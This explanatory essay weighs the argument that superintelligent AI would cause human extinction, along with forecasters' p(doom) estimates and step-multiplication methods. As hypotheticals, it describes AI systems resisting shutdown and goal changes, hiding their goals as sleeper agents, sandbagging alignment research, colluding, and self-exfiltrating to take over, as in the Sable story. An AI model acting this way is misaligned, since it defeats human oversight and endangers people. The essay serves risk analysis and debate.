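# Arguments against the claim that advanced AI will cause human extinction, and which parts of the misalignment case critics accept

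## The argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, step by step

The claim that advanced artificial intelligence will cause human extinction is a forecast about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built such a system yet. The claim's best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI is a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was published in September 2025. *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026), by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, recounts that the book became a New York Times bestseller and drew endorsements from eminent people as well as many hostile reviews. MIRI's essay *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025),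 published on its website in February 2025, states the case more briefly. Yudkowsky and Soares are among its six authors, but it was written independently of the book.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that if any group builds superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of their book). They give no date. They think it is possible to align a superintelligence, that is, to give it the goals its developers intend. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, stresses in his review of the book that they expect trial and error would solve the problem if humanity could survive the errors.

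Put in order, the argument has six steps:

1. Someone builds superintelligence.
2. It pursues goals.
3. Those goals are not the ones its developers intended.
4. The goals lead it to seek power over humans.
5. It succeeds.
6. Everyone dies.

### From building superintelligence to unintended goals

The case for step 1 starts with the leading AI developers, which aim to build systems that can do anything a human can do and stand to profit if they succeed. MIRI adds that progress has no natural reason to stop at human ability. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from knowing nothing about the game to surpassing every human player in three days. AI that does AI research could also speed up its own improvement. MIRI would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two of the essay's writing,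 and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

In MIRI's usage, a system pursues a goal if it persistently changes the world in ways that yield a specific long-term outcome, whether or not it has feelings. Stockfish, the leading chess program, qualifies because it finds another route towards winning whatever its opponent does. MIRI expects superintelligence to pursue goals because, in its view, solving long problems in a surprising world is essentially the same thing. To finish a large engineering project, for example, a system has to anticipate obstacles, replan and keep going. Yudkowsky and Soares see an early example in OpenAI's model o1, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). During a test of computer break-ins, o1 came upon a server that the programmers had forgotten to start, so it found an open port, started the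 server and completed the task.

The claim that an AI would have the wrong goals starts from how AIs are built. Developers begin with billions of random numbers, called weights, which determine how the system turns an input into an output. An automatic procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to make the right output more probable, and repeats this billions of times. Developers therefore do not write an AI's motives into it line by line, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the result "grown, not crafted". A developer can read all the weights and still not know what behaviour they will produce, much as parents cannot work out a baby's character from its DNA.

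This procedure acts on behaviour, and many different motives can produce the same behaviour. To show why an AI's goals might depart from its training, the book's online supplement uses the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up with a preference for smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, or most likely a jumble of preferences like these. Any of these would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour once the system was smarter or had more control over its surroundings.

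Yudkowsky and Soares use human evolution as their main precedent. Natural selection "trained" our ancestors for one result, passing on their genes, but they acquired drives, such as a taste for sugar, that merely happened to serve that result in prehistoric conditions. Technology then weakened that link. People invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy, and few took much interest when sperm and egg banks offered the chance of hundreds of offspring. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that even a simple and exact training target need not become the goal of the mind that training produces. Critics dispute how closely AI training resembles natural selection.

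MIRI therefore separates two problems. Outer alignment is choosing a goal that would be safe for a very capable system to pursue, and inner alignment is getting a system to adopt any chosen goal. MIRI thinks inner alignment is the more fundamental problem. It considers the old story of the genie who grants a badly worded wish too hopeful, because the genie pursues the goal it is given and developers do not yet know how to make an AI do that.

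Engineers normally deal with faults like these by letting things fail and trying again. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that this will not work here because "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal". Developers can experiment freely on systems too weak to take over the world, but sooner or later they must rely on one that could, and a failure then would leave nobody alive to learn from it. The book compares them to engineers who launch a space probe, whose defects often appear only when it is far out of reach. Good behaviour in earlier tests provides limited reassurance, because a system with bad goals would also behave well if it had enough sense to wait for its opportunity.

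The argument does not depend on AI improving suddenly. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *The Problem*, one defender compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Its owners may have ten years with the young dragon instead of a day, but what they learn must still work the first time they face a dragon that can defeat the army. On this view, developers can learn a great deal from weak AI systems, but those lessons have to work on strong ones on the first try.

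### From unintended goals to extinction

Step 4 does not require anyone to know what the unintended goals are. It rests on two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*, developing earlier work by Stephen Omohundro. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals all give an agent reasons to seek the same intermediate things, including survival, resources and power. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, the sand-counting machine would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not count sand while off. It would also have a reason to stop people from changing its goals, since it would count less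 sand if it had different ones. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its own goals so that others will trust it, and he limited his claim to what "many intelligent agents" are likely to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a new superintelligence in the supplement's *Instrumental Convergence*. People could switch it off, rewrite it, or build a second superintelligence with which it would have to share resources. Almost any goal that more resources would help it achieve therefore gives it a motive to make humans unable to interfere, and to do so early. Yudkowsky and Soares write that the issue "is not malice, but indifference".

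For step 5, MIRI asks the reader to picture a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think ten thousand times faster than ordinary people. In one week they would do nearly two hundred years of thinking. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects a superintelligence to reduce the delay by testing less and by working with very small machines or engineered microbes, which allow quick experiments. MIRI also expects it to hide its intentions until it could win. In the book, the authors compare the contest to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army, and they tell a long story in which an AI named Sable steals a copy of itself, starts a pandemic and takes over. They do not offer the story as a prediction. They think one can be sure a superintelligence would win without knowing how, just as one can be sure the chess program Stockfish will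 beat a human without being able to name its moves.

Extinction then follows, on their account, without the AI having to want it. MIRI describes three routes:

- **Resources.** People need air, water, food and sunlight, all of which consist of matter or energy that would serve other ends.
- **Rivalry.** Living humans might build a competing superintelligence, so an AI with an easy way to remove that possibility would probably use it.
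- **Side effects.** Factories that copy themselves could multiply so fast that their waste and heat make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

The comparison in the book is with orangutans. Most people wish them well, and people destroy their forests anyway because they want the land.

Two further premises are meant to rule out the possibility that the AI would leave some people alone. The first is that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, so the AI would have no use for them. MIRI's example is the horse. Trade between the strong and the weak can benefit both, but people did not keep trading with horses once cars did the work better. The second premise is that the AI would not care about humans even slightly. This matters a lot because a very powerful system might need only a little concern to spare people, and several critics who accept the first five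 steps reject this premise.

### Three claims that people confuse

"AI will kill us all" can stand for at least three different claims, and evidence for one may be no evidence for another.

The strongest claim is that extinction is near certain if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods. This is the book's thesis, though its authors sometimes word it less firmly. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Soares called the death of everyone "the most likely outcome", which would be true even if the probability were 60 per cent.

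Another claim is that extinction is likely, or has some stated probability, by a certain date. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said he would tell governments that there is a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity in the next 20 years. Such an estimate depends on both how dangerous superintelligence would be and how likely it is to arrive in time. Someone who thinks superintelligence would have a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone, but only a 20 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years, should put the risk over that period at 19 per cent. MIRI's best-known estimate, from its research leadership, is that extinction is more than 90 per cent likely without an aggressive policy response from governments. That estimate already includes any chance that developers fail to build superintelligence.

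The weakest claim is that extinction is likely enough to matter. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement of this kind in 2023, signed by Hinton and many other leading researchers. It ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority but gives no probability. Yudkowsky and Soares believe a much stronger claim, but they do not think their policy depends on it. In the supplement's *Are you just pessimistic?* they write that a reader who is persuaded only that the odds of extinction are fifty-fifty already has ample reason to support an aggressive international response.

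### What p(doom) measures

Extinction means the death of every human. An AI takeover means that AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes, whether or not people survive. Disempowerment means that humans permanently lose control over their future while some or all of them survive. Existential catastrophe means extinction or any other permanent destruction of humanity's prospects, so it includes disempowerment. Scholars commonly use this wider concept. For example, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) defines the field of AI existential safety by risks at least comparable to extinction in moral significance.

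A person's p(doom) is their probability that AI ends in catastrophe, but people mean different things by catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster, Maria, imagines a hundred ways the century might go. In 4 of them, AI kills every human. In another 21, AI systems take permanent control and at least some people live on under them. Neither happens in the remaining 75. Maria's p(doom) is 25 per cent if catastrophe means existential catastrophe, which includes both outcomes, but 4 per cent if it means extinction. A newspaper that printed the first number as the chance that everyone dies would overstate her view about sixfold.

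Published figures are ambiguous in the same way. Hinton has put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years at 10 per cent. In April 2024 he also put the risk "of the existential threat" at more than 50 per cent. He worded the second estimate differently and gave no period for it, so readers cannot tell from the two numbers alone whether he had become more worried.

A critic can reject one of the six steps and accept the rest, and the remaining danger depends on which one they reject. Someone who rejects step 1 thinks that superintelligence will not arrive, or not for a long time, but may agree that it would be deadly if it did. Someone who rejects step 3 expects ordinary training to produce acceptable goals. Someone who rejects step 5 expects AI systems to try to seize power and fail, perhaps after doing great harm. Someone who rejects only step 6 still expects humanity to lose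 control of its future permanently, and could report a p(doom) as high as MIRI's while denying that everyone will die.

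## Forecasters who accept misaligned goals but not near-certain extinction

Some experienced forecasters agree with Yudkowsky and Soares that AI may acquire goals nobody intended, but think extinction is far from certain. One is Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In September 2025 he published an account of his "award-winning forecasting strategy", with a headline that ranked him the number 3 forecaster. Forecasters earn such rankings on questions that resolve fairly soon, so his record is better evidence of sound general judgement than of accuracy about superintelligence.

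Wildeford (2025) reviewed the book in his newsletter, *The Power Law*, two days after its release, under the title "If We Build AI Superintelligence, Do We All Die?". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who admires the book, reports in his round-up *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Wildeford found its central claims overconfident and warned about the downsides of shutting AI development down. Wildeford describes himself as "very optimistic" about superintelligence, but thinks that anyone who is not a bit of a doomer has failed to grasp the subject. He still found the book both "very depressing" and "a much-needed missing piece", because he worries that the world is not yet paranoid enough to survive the technology.

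In an online discussion, a commenter who is apparently Wildeford (another participant greets him as Peter) gave a p(doom) of 20 to 30 per cent and a probability of literal extinction under 5 per cent. His p(doom) is higher because it also includes disempowerment, a category he calls "pretty big". That category includes stable totalitarianism and a gradual slide into powerlessness, and he allows that people in it might even have nice lives. Extinction makes up less than a quarter of his p(doom) if the total is 20 per cent, and less than a sixth if it is 30.

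In many of the futures he fears, then, AI takes control (step 5) but people survive (step 6 fails). Others may not involve misaligned goals, since a dictator could use perfectly obedient AI to run a stable tyranny. He also leaves a 70 to 80 per cent chance of no such catastrophe, so in most of his futures the argument fails before step 6, though his figures don't show at which step.

### Scott Alexander's 20 per cent

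Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. His p(doom) is 20 per cent, close to Wildeford's, but the two mean quite different things by the term.

Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, defines a "point of no return" after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He puts the chance that the first AIs to pass this point will want to do so at 20 per cent. If they do not, he sees a 30 per cent chance that something else permanently curtails humanity's potential, such as partly misaligned AI, AI loyal to a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered plague on the way to superintelligence. His total probability of existential catastrophe is therefore about 44 per cent (20 per cent plus 30 per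 cent of the remaining 80). Although he and Wildeford would appear next to each other in a list of p(doom) figures, his estimate for extinction is at least four times Wildeford's.

Alexander accepts much of the extinction argument. He sees an even chance that AI able to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs will exist by 2034, and an even chance that the point of no return will follow within ten years. His 20 per cent estimate applies to AIs that could already defeat humanity. It rests on his doubt that those AIs will be hostile, not on people's ability to defeat a hostile superintelligence.

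He would put the chance of hostility at 50 per cent if companies pursued safety only as far as normal commercial incentives encouraged. He reasons that values like ours are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, and that many current AIs already cheat on their tasks. But language models also seem friendly and appear to have learned what human values are. Given the effort that companies actually make, he lowers the figure to 20 per cent, mainly because he thinks AI itself may solve the alignment problem before any AI can win. He concedes that he is more optimistic than most specialists, probably because he does not understand their techniques well enough to see the flaws.

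### Help from AIs that cannot yet win

Alexander had set out this reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* in March 2023, when his estimate was around 33 per cent. He grants, for the sake of argument, that a superintelligence could have a single all-consuming goal, that this goal would be the wrong one, and that the system could invent weapons to kill everyone at once. He calls such a system a world-killer. But developers will build many generations of weaker AI first, and he expects people to get useful work out of them. These weaker systems might have no goals of their own, or goals that match ours in ordinary conditions, or so little power that people can coerce or bargain with them.

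The weaker AIs would also have much better working conditions. A world-killing AI must invent its weapons alone and in secret, which takes more intelligence than Einstein or von Neumann had. Weaker AIs working to prevent a catastrophe can have as much computing power as they want, all the relevant data, and human colleagues to run their experiments. Alexander therefore expects AIs clever enough to prevent the catastrophe to arrive before one clever enough to cause it.

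He imagines several ways they could help. Millions of AIs as able as Einstein might work on alignment for the equivalent of centuries of human thought. Engineers might learn from each generation's failures and apply the fixes to the next, or the failures might frighten people into slowing down. Friendly AIs might also prevent particular kinds of attack. If they noticed in 2050 that a certain virus could become a superpathogen, millions of them could work on vaccines, which would protect people from the first AI that tried to use it.

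Alexander keeps both parts of this argument, the help and the visible failures, in his later Astral Codex Ten post. He estimates a 50 per cent chance of a warning shot before the point of no return. A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI incident, or a near miss, that could prompt people to act before a worse one. He counts only incidents that frighten people about AI as much as the attacks of 11 September 2001 frightened them about terrorism, or as much as COVID frightened them about disease in March 2020.

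He expects such an incident because AIs are becoming more capable faster than they are ceasing to make their stupidest mistakes. One of them might control something important, want to do harm and plan it competently, yet still lack the sense to wait. Even a perfectly rational AI might act early, because most AIs should expect their developers to replace them before any AI can win, and a small chance of success is better than none.

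His reasons for doubt are also substantial. People will probably be slow to give AI control of dangerous systems, so the first AI able to do great damage may be a superintelligence in a laboratory, with good reason to wait. Companies and journalists can dismiss smaller failures, such as a crashed self-driving car, as ordinary bugs. MIRI is more pessimistic and, as Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, does not expect enough of a warning shot to justify putting off the hard decisions until one happens.

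### AIs that hide their goals

The argument depends on some AI misbehaving before any AI is able to overpower humanity. That might not happen, because a capable AI could behave well until it was strong enough.

Alexander develops this objection in his 2023 essay. He imagines developers who train an AI to make cake but end up with one that wants a peculiar arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this goal 94 per cent, but a crystal that no human wants satisfies it 99.9 per cent. If the AI starts making crystals, people will switch it off or retrain it, so it does better to bake excellent cakes until nobody can interfere. An American secretly devoted to the Soviet Union would similarly join the CIA instead of proclaiming his loyalty in public. Most people can't keep up such a life for years because they lie badly, grow fond of their friends and mostly want ordinary things, but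 an AI might have none of these weaknesses.

If the weaker AIs are sleeper agents of this kind, relying on their help is dangerous, because when asked to solve alignment they produce a convincing solution that does not work. Engineers fix the faults of AIs too stupid to hide them, but miss the more important faults of AIs that can. Nobody sees a frightening failure, since failing openly would not serve the AIs' goals. Such AIs would also be useless as guards against a world-killing AI, because they would secretly be on its side.

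In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander considers an AI that "sandbags" alignment research by pretending to work on the problem and failing on purpose. He replies that a misaligned AI would need the results for itself, because it would want its successor to share its goals and not some third set. It would have to do the research properly while giving people false results, which is harder than failing. Overseers might catch it with lie detectors or by examining its internal workings, or they might promise one AI a share of the future for exposing the others.

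The reply has some force, but it depends on the detectors working. In the scenario Alexander thinks most likely, developers train AIs against the detectors, which sometimes removes the scheming and sometimes teaches the AIs to hide it better. Detection eventually succeeds, partly because good things turn out to be "correlated in a very lucky way", and Alexander says a small change to the story would have the AIs win instead.

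Defenders of the book also repeat its point about the first dangerous try, which would apply even if weak AIs hid nothing. Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible*, her *Asterisk* review, that gradual progress would give people many chances to catch misbehaving AIs. Max Harms replies in *Contra Collier on IABIED* that even a failed AI takeover would not give people experience with AIs strong enough to succeed.

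Harms is right that no rehearsal would be exact, but Alexander's argument doesn't require an exact one. He hopes that a remedy for one generation of AI will at least partly work for the next, which is more reasonable the less the generations differ. But an AI's incentives can change abruptly even when its abilities grow smoothly. A patient AI has no reason to rebel while it would lose, but gains one as soon as it would probably win. After that point, lessons about honest mistakes should still apply much better than lessons about loyalty.

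### What would make each side right

The risk of extinction depends heavily on how early AIs become coherent, meaning that they consistently pursue one goal. Alexander expects everyone to die if this happens at an IQ of something like 150, but expects people to muddle through if it happens at 1,000. An AI that became coherent early could hide its goal during the years when people were relying on its help. He thinks coherence will probably grow gradually, and was surprised by how much the GPT models could do with so little of it. Pessimists answer that training a capable system hard enough towards a target tends to produce one that pursues some goal single-mindedly.

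People must also be able to check an AI's alignment research without being able to do it themselves. It took someone like Newton to invent calculus, but anyone who uses it can confirm that it gives right answers. If alignment research can be checked in the same way, even a disloyal AI could be useful. But if the AI's solution is a string of incomprehensible characters and an assurance that it works, people can only trust it. One of Alexander's friends points out that Newton's theory of gravity also seemed correct to everyone who used it, and that it took Einstein to find the flaw. Alexander answers that people could start with research they can test. For example, they could try a proposed method for reading an AI's internal workings on many other AIs.

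A third condition is how long it takes to get from a brilliant AI to one that could kill everyone. An AI that killed everyone with a pandemic or nuclear weapons would also stop the power stations it runs on. To survive, it would first have to control most of industry through robots, or invent tiny self-copying machines (nanotechnology) that could replace it. Yudkowsky thinks an AI only slightly cleverer than the greatest human geniuses might invent such machines, which would leave very little time for help from weaker AIs. Some scientists think the machines are impossible. If so, this would take much longer, but people would still not be safe, because sleeper agents could wait while humans handed them more and more of the economy and the armed forces.

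AIs might also conspire against humans. Alexander doubts that an AI that wants sugar crystals would have much reason to join one that wants protein crystals, since humans could offer either of them a deal. He adds that millions of AIs would have to discuss a revolt at length, and people could overhear them. He is less comfortable about a company running hundreds of millions of copies of one system that communicate at inhuman speed. Yudkowsky fears that superintelligences could make binding agreements with each other without any discussion that people could intercept.

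Finally, catching a sleeper agent helps only if it makes people suspect every similar AI. They might instead decide that one robot went wrong in an odd situation and that the rest are fine. In 2023 Alexander was not very hopeful that people would suspect the others, though the alarm over fairly mild misbehaviour by Microsoft's Bing chatbot had encouraged him a little.

### Revisions in 2026

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2026) raised his estimate to 17.42 per cent, from 3.38 per cent a year earlier. He was nevertheless reassured that a series of high-profile but non-catastrophic incidents, in which AIs escaped their developers' control, had drawn a flurry of interest from AI companies and governments. He concluded that the year had "disproven" the fear that AI would jump from harmless to deadly with no time to respond.

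That claim is too strong. The incidents show that some AIs misbehave visibly long before they can win, as Alexander expected, but they cannot show how many others are hiding their goals. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument also does not depend on a sudden jump. And a flurry of interest is well below the alarm that Alexander requires of a warning shot.

Eli Lifland, whom Alexander's 2023 essay describes as a top competitive forecaster and lists at 35 per cent, revised his AI timelines during 2026. He works with Daniel Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. In November, the evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate,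 mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI so good at research that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

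Their predicted dates have been both too early and too late. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model assigned a probability of less than 4 per cent to the acceleration they inferred from METR's report three months later.

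Others also became more alarmed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose estimate Alexander listed as 10 to 20 per cent in 2023, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause. Christiano's warning is about takeover, not extinction. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, and thinks it possible but unlikely that humanity will pass the point of no return that year.

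Shorter timelines matter to Alexander's case because he is counting on help from AIs much like a superhuman AI researcher. In his most likely future, AIs as good as the best human alignment researchers appear in the early 2030s and have until late in the decade to prepare for superintelligence. Lifland and his colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher years earlier, warn that companies are not on track to align it, and think that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. Faster progress might leave people only months to check the AIs' work, though the AIs could still do centuries of thinking in that time because they can run quickly and in great numbers.

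## Estimates made by multiplying the steps

A forecaster who doubts the extinction argument can show where the doubt lies by giving every step its own probability and multiplying. Each probability has to be conditional, which means that it assumes all the earlier steps have already happened. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and, if it rains, an 80 per cent chance that the organisers cancel a match. Multiplying the two gives a 40 per cent chance of both. This rule is a theorem of probability theory, so critics of the method object to the numbers people put into it.

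### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) is the template for estimates of this kind. Carlsmith, then a research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system need not be a superintelligence, but it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands reasonably well what it could gain from power over people.

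Superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions, later scored the same premises. The forecasting company Good Judgment ran the exercise, and Open Philanthropy recommended a contract of $231,000 to support it. The table sets their medians from May 2023 beside Carlsmith's original figures, as Carlsmith (2023) reports them in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*

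| Premise | What it claims will be true by 2070, if the premises above it are | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It is possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment Difficulty | It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
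| High-Impact Failures | Some deployed systems seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | This grows until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Product | | about 5% | about 0.2% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. None of these totals is a probability of extinction. Carlsmith's premises follow the extinction argument only as far as step 5, where AI gains power over humans. He then considers whether that would be a catastrophe even if people survived.

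Carlsmith found Alignment Difficulty especially hard to judge. He expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any circumstances, but a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets. Developers would be watching for deception, and he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems in advance. He gave Disempowerment only 40 per cent because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control.

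The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about Timelines, Incentives and Alignment Difficulty. Multiplying their probabilities for these three premises gives 42 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for his. Their overall estimate was lower because they thought the later steps were much less likely. Carlsmith's probability was 2.6 times theirs for High-Impact Failures and eight times theirs for Disempowerment. Even if misaligned AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, they gave it only a 1 in 20 chance of going on to disempower humanity.

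The forecasters also disagreed with Carlsmith about the Catastrophe premise, but he regards it as largely a question of ethics, on which he sees less reason to defer to them. Replacing their 40 per cent with his 95 per cent raises their product from 0.2 to 0.5 per cent, which is still only a tenth of his.

Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters' estimates. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, he doubted how well their track record applied to such long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. He conceded that the result made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, since he would have become more confident if they had agreed.

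### The 2.6 per cent estimate

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who writes about philosophy, made a shorter calculation in his 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He listed five things that could prevent disaster and gave each a probability, assuming that the ones before it had failed. Max Harms quotes the list in his reply, *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*:

- a 10 per cent chance that people never build superintelligent agents;
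- a 70 per cent chance that ordinary training gives them acceptable goals (alignment by default);
- a 70 per cent chance that more sophisticated methods align them if ordinary training doesn't;
- a 60 per cent chance that people shut AI down after a near miss or other warning shot;
- a 20 per cent chance that the AI is unable to kill or otherwise disempower everyone.

To get the probability of disaster, he multiplies the chances that each of these fails:

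0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 per cent

By his estimates, people never build superintelligence in 100 out of 1,000 possible futures. Ordinary training aligns the AI in 630, and better methods align it in another 189. People shut the AI down in 49, and in 6 it tries to take over but can't. The remaining 26 end in disaster. His optimism therefore depends almost entirely on alignment. If he had put the chance of failure at 60 per cent instead of 30 for each alignment step, his estimate of the chance of disaster would have been about 10 per cent.

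He calls the 2.6 per cent his credence in "extinction from misalignment", but his last step also counts futures in which AI disempowers people without killing them. When Harms checked with him, he agreed that the figure covers both. His probability of extinction alone must be lower, though he doesn't say by how much. The figure also leaves out deliberate misuse. He puts the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways at about 8 per cent.

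Bentham's Bulldog calls himself "a rosy optimist" by the standards of people who have studied the subject, but he thinks his readers are much more likely to die from misaligned superintelligence than in a car accident. He encourages many of them to look for work in alignment.

He also uses the arithmetic to argue against near-certainty. Even if each of the five safeguards had a 90 per cent chance of failing, the chance that all of them failed would be only 59 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of disaster, someone would have to be about 99 per cent sure at every step. This is a fair challenge to anyone who is almost certain that AI will kill everyone. It is less effective against Yudkowsky and Soares. Their thesis is about what happens if someone builds superintelligence, so the first of the five steps doesn't count against it.

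### The multiple stage fallacy

Yudkowsky had objected to this style of reasoning years earlier. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each. By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's method then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put the chance at about 75 per cent.

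Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, blames three errors for results like this:

1. People don't update enough on the earlier steps. A world in which Trump has won the early primaries is one in which he is a much stronger candidate than Silver supposed, but it is hard to feel the force of that while it is still hypothetical.
2. People overlook other routes to the same result, so they treat a step as necessary when it isn't. For example, Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that Trump won enough delegates to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth stage.
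3. People avoid extreme probabilities. Someone who never goes above 80 per cent will give any six-step story at most a 26 per cent chance, and any ten-step story at most 11 per cent, whatever the story is about.

Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should reason this way at all, which goes too far. The errors he describes are in the inputs, and a forecaster can try to avoid them. His worst example was a page by Jeff Kaufman on the odds that people frozen after death will one day be revived. Kaufman answered, in a reply appended to the post, that his probabilities were already conditional. In the comments, someone quotes a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalling that its top forecasters multiplied steps all the time.

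Carlsmith knew of the objection, so he rewrote his argument with three premises instead of six and again got about 5 per cent (65 × 35 × 20 per cent). He admits that this is a weak test because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six. He also argues that guessing the total directly can hide how many things have to be true at once.

The superforecasters' answers may show the fallacy. Their medians for the steps multiply to 0.2 per cent, but their overall estimate for the same set of premises was 1 per cent, five times as high. Part of the gap could come from using medians, however, which can create a gap even when no forecaster has reasoned badly. Suppose three forecasters give two steps probabilities of 60 and 10 per cent, 10 and 60 per cent, and 10 and 10 per cent. The median for each step is 10 per cent, so the medians multiply to 1 per cent. But the forecasters' own totals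 are 6, 6 and 1 per cent, and the median of those is 6 per cent.

### Steps with a common cause

Failing to update matters most when several steps depend on the same unknown fact. For instance, whether ordinary training works and whether better methods work both depend on how hard alignment is. If ordinary training fails, alignment is more likely to be hard, and the better methods are more likely to fail too.

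A calculation with two scenarios shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that alignment is hard, in which case ordinary training and better methods each have a 90 per cent chance of failing. Otherwise alignment is easy, and each has a 10 per cent chance of failing. Looked at separately, each has a 30 per cent chance of failing:

0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

These are the numbers Bentham's Bulldog uses. Multiplying 0.3 by 0.3 gives a 9 per cent chance that both fail. But the true chance in this example is 21 per cent:

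0.25 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.21

If ordinary training has failed, the probability that better methods also fail is 70 per cent (0.21 ÷ 0.30), not 30 per cent. With that correction and his other figures unchanged, the total rises from 2.6 to about 6 per cent.

This doesn't prove his estimate is too low. He says his 30 per cent for the better methods already assumes that ordinary training has failed. If it does, he has made the correction, and the example shows how much his estimate depends on that. Connections between steps can also lower a total. For example, an AI that resists every attempt to align it might misbehave more openly, which would make people more likely to shut it down.

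### Routes that skip a step

Carlsmith accepts that the product of his probabilities is a lower bound for catastrophes of the kind he describes, because some of them don't need every premise. People might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. They might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or a system that falls short of his definition might seek power anyway. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

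Soares and Eli Lifland see a more basic problem than a few missing cases. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Lifland argues that Carlsmith should estimate how likely people are to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how likely they are to avoid catastrophe. On that view, safety is the outcome that requires many steps to go right, and multiplying the same moderate probabilities for those steps would give a small chance of survival.

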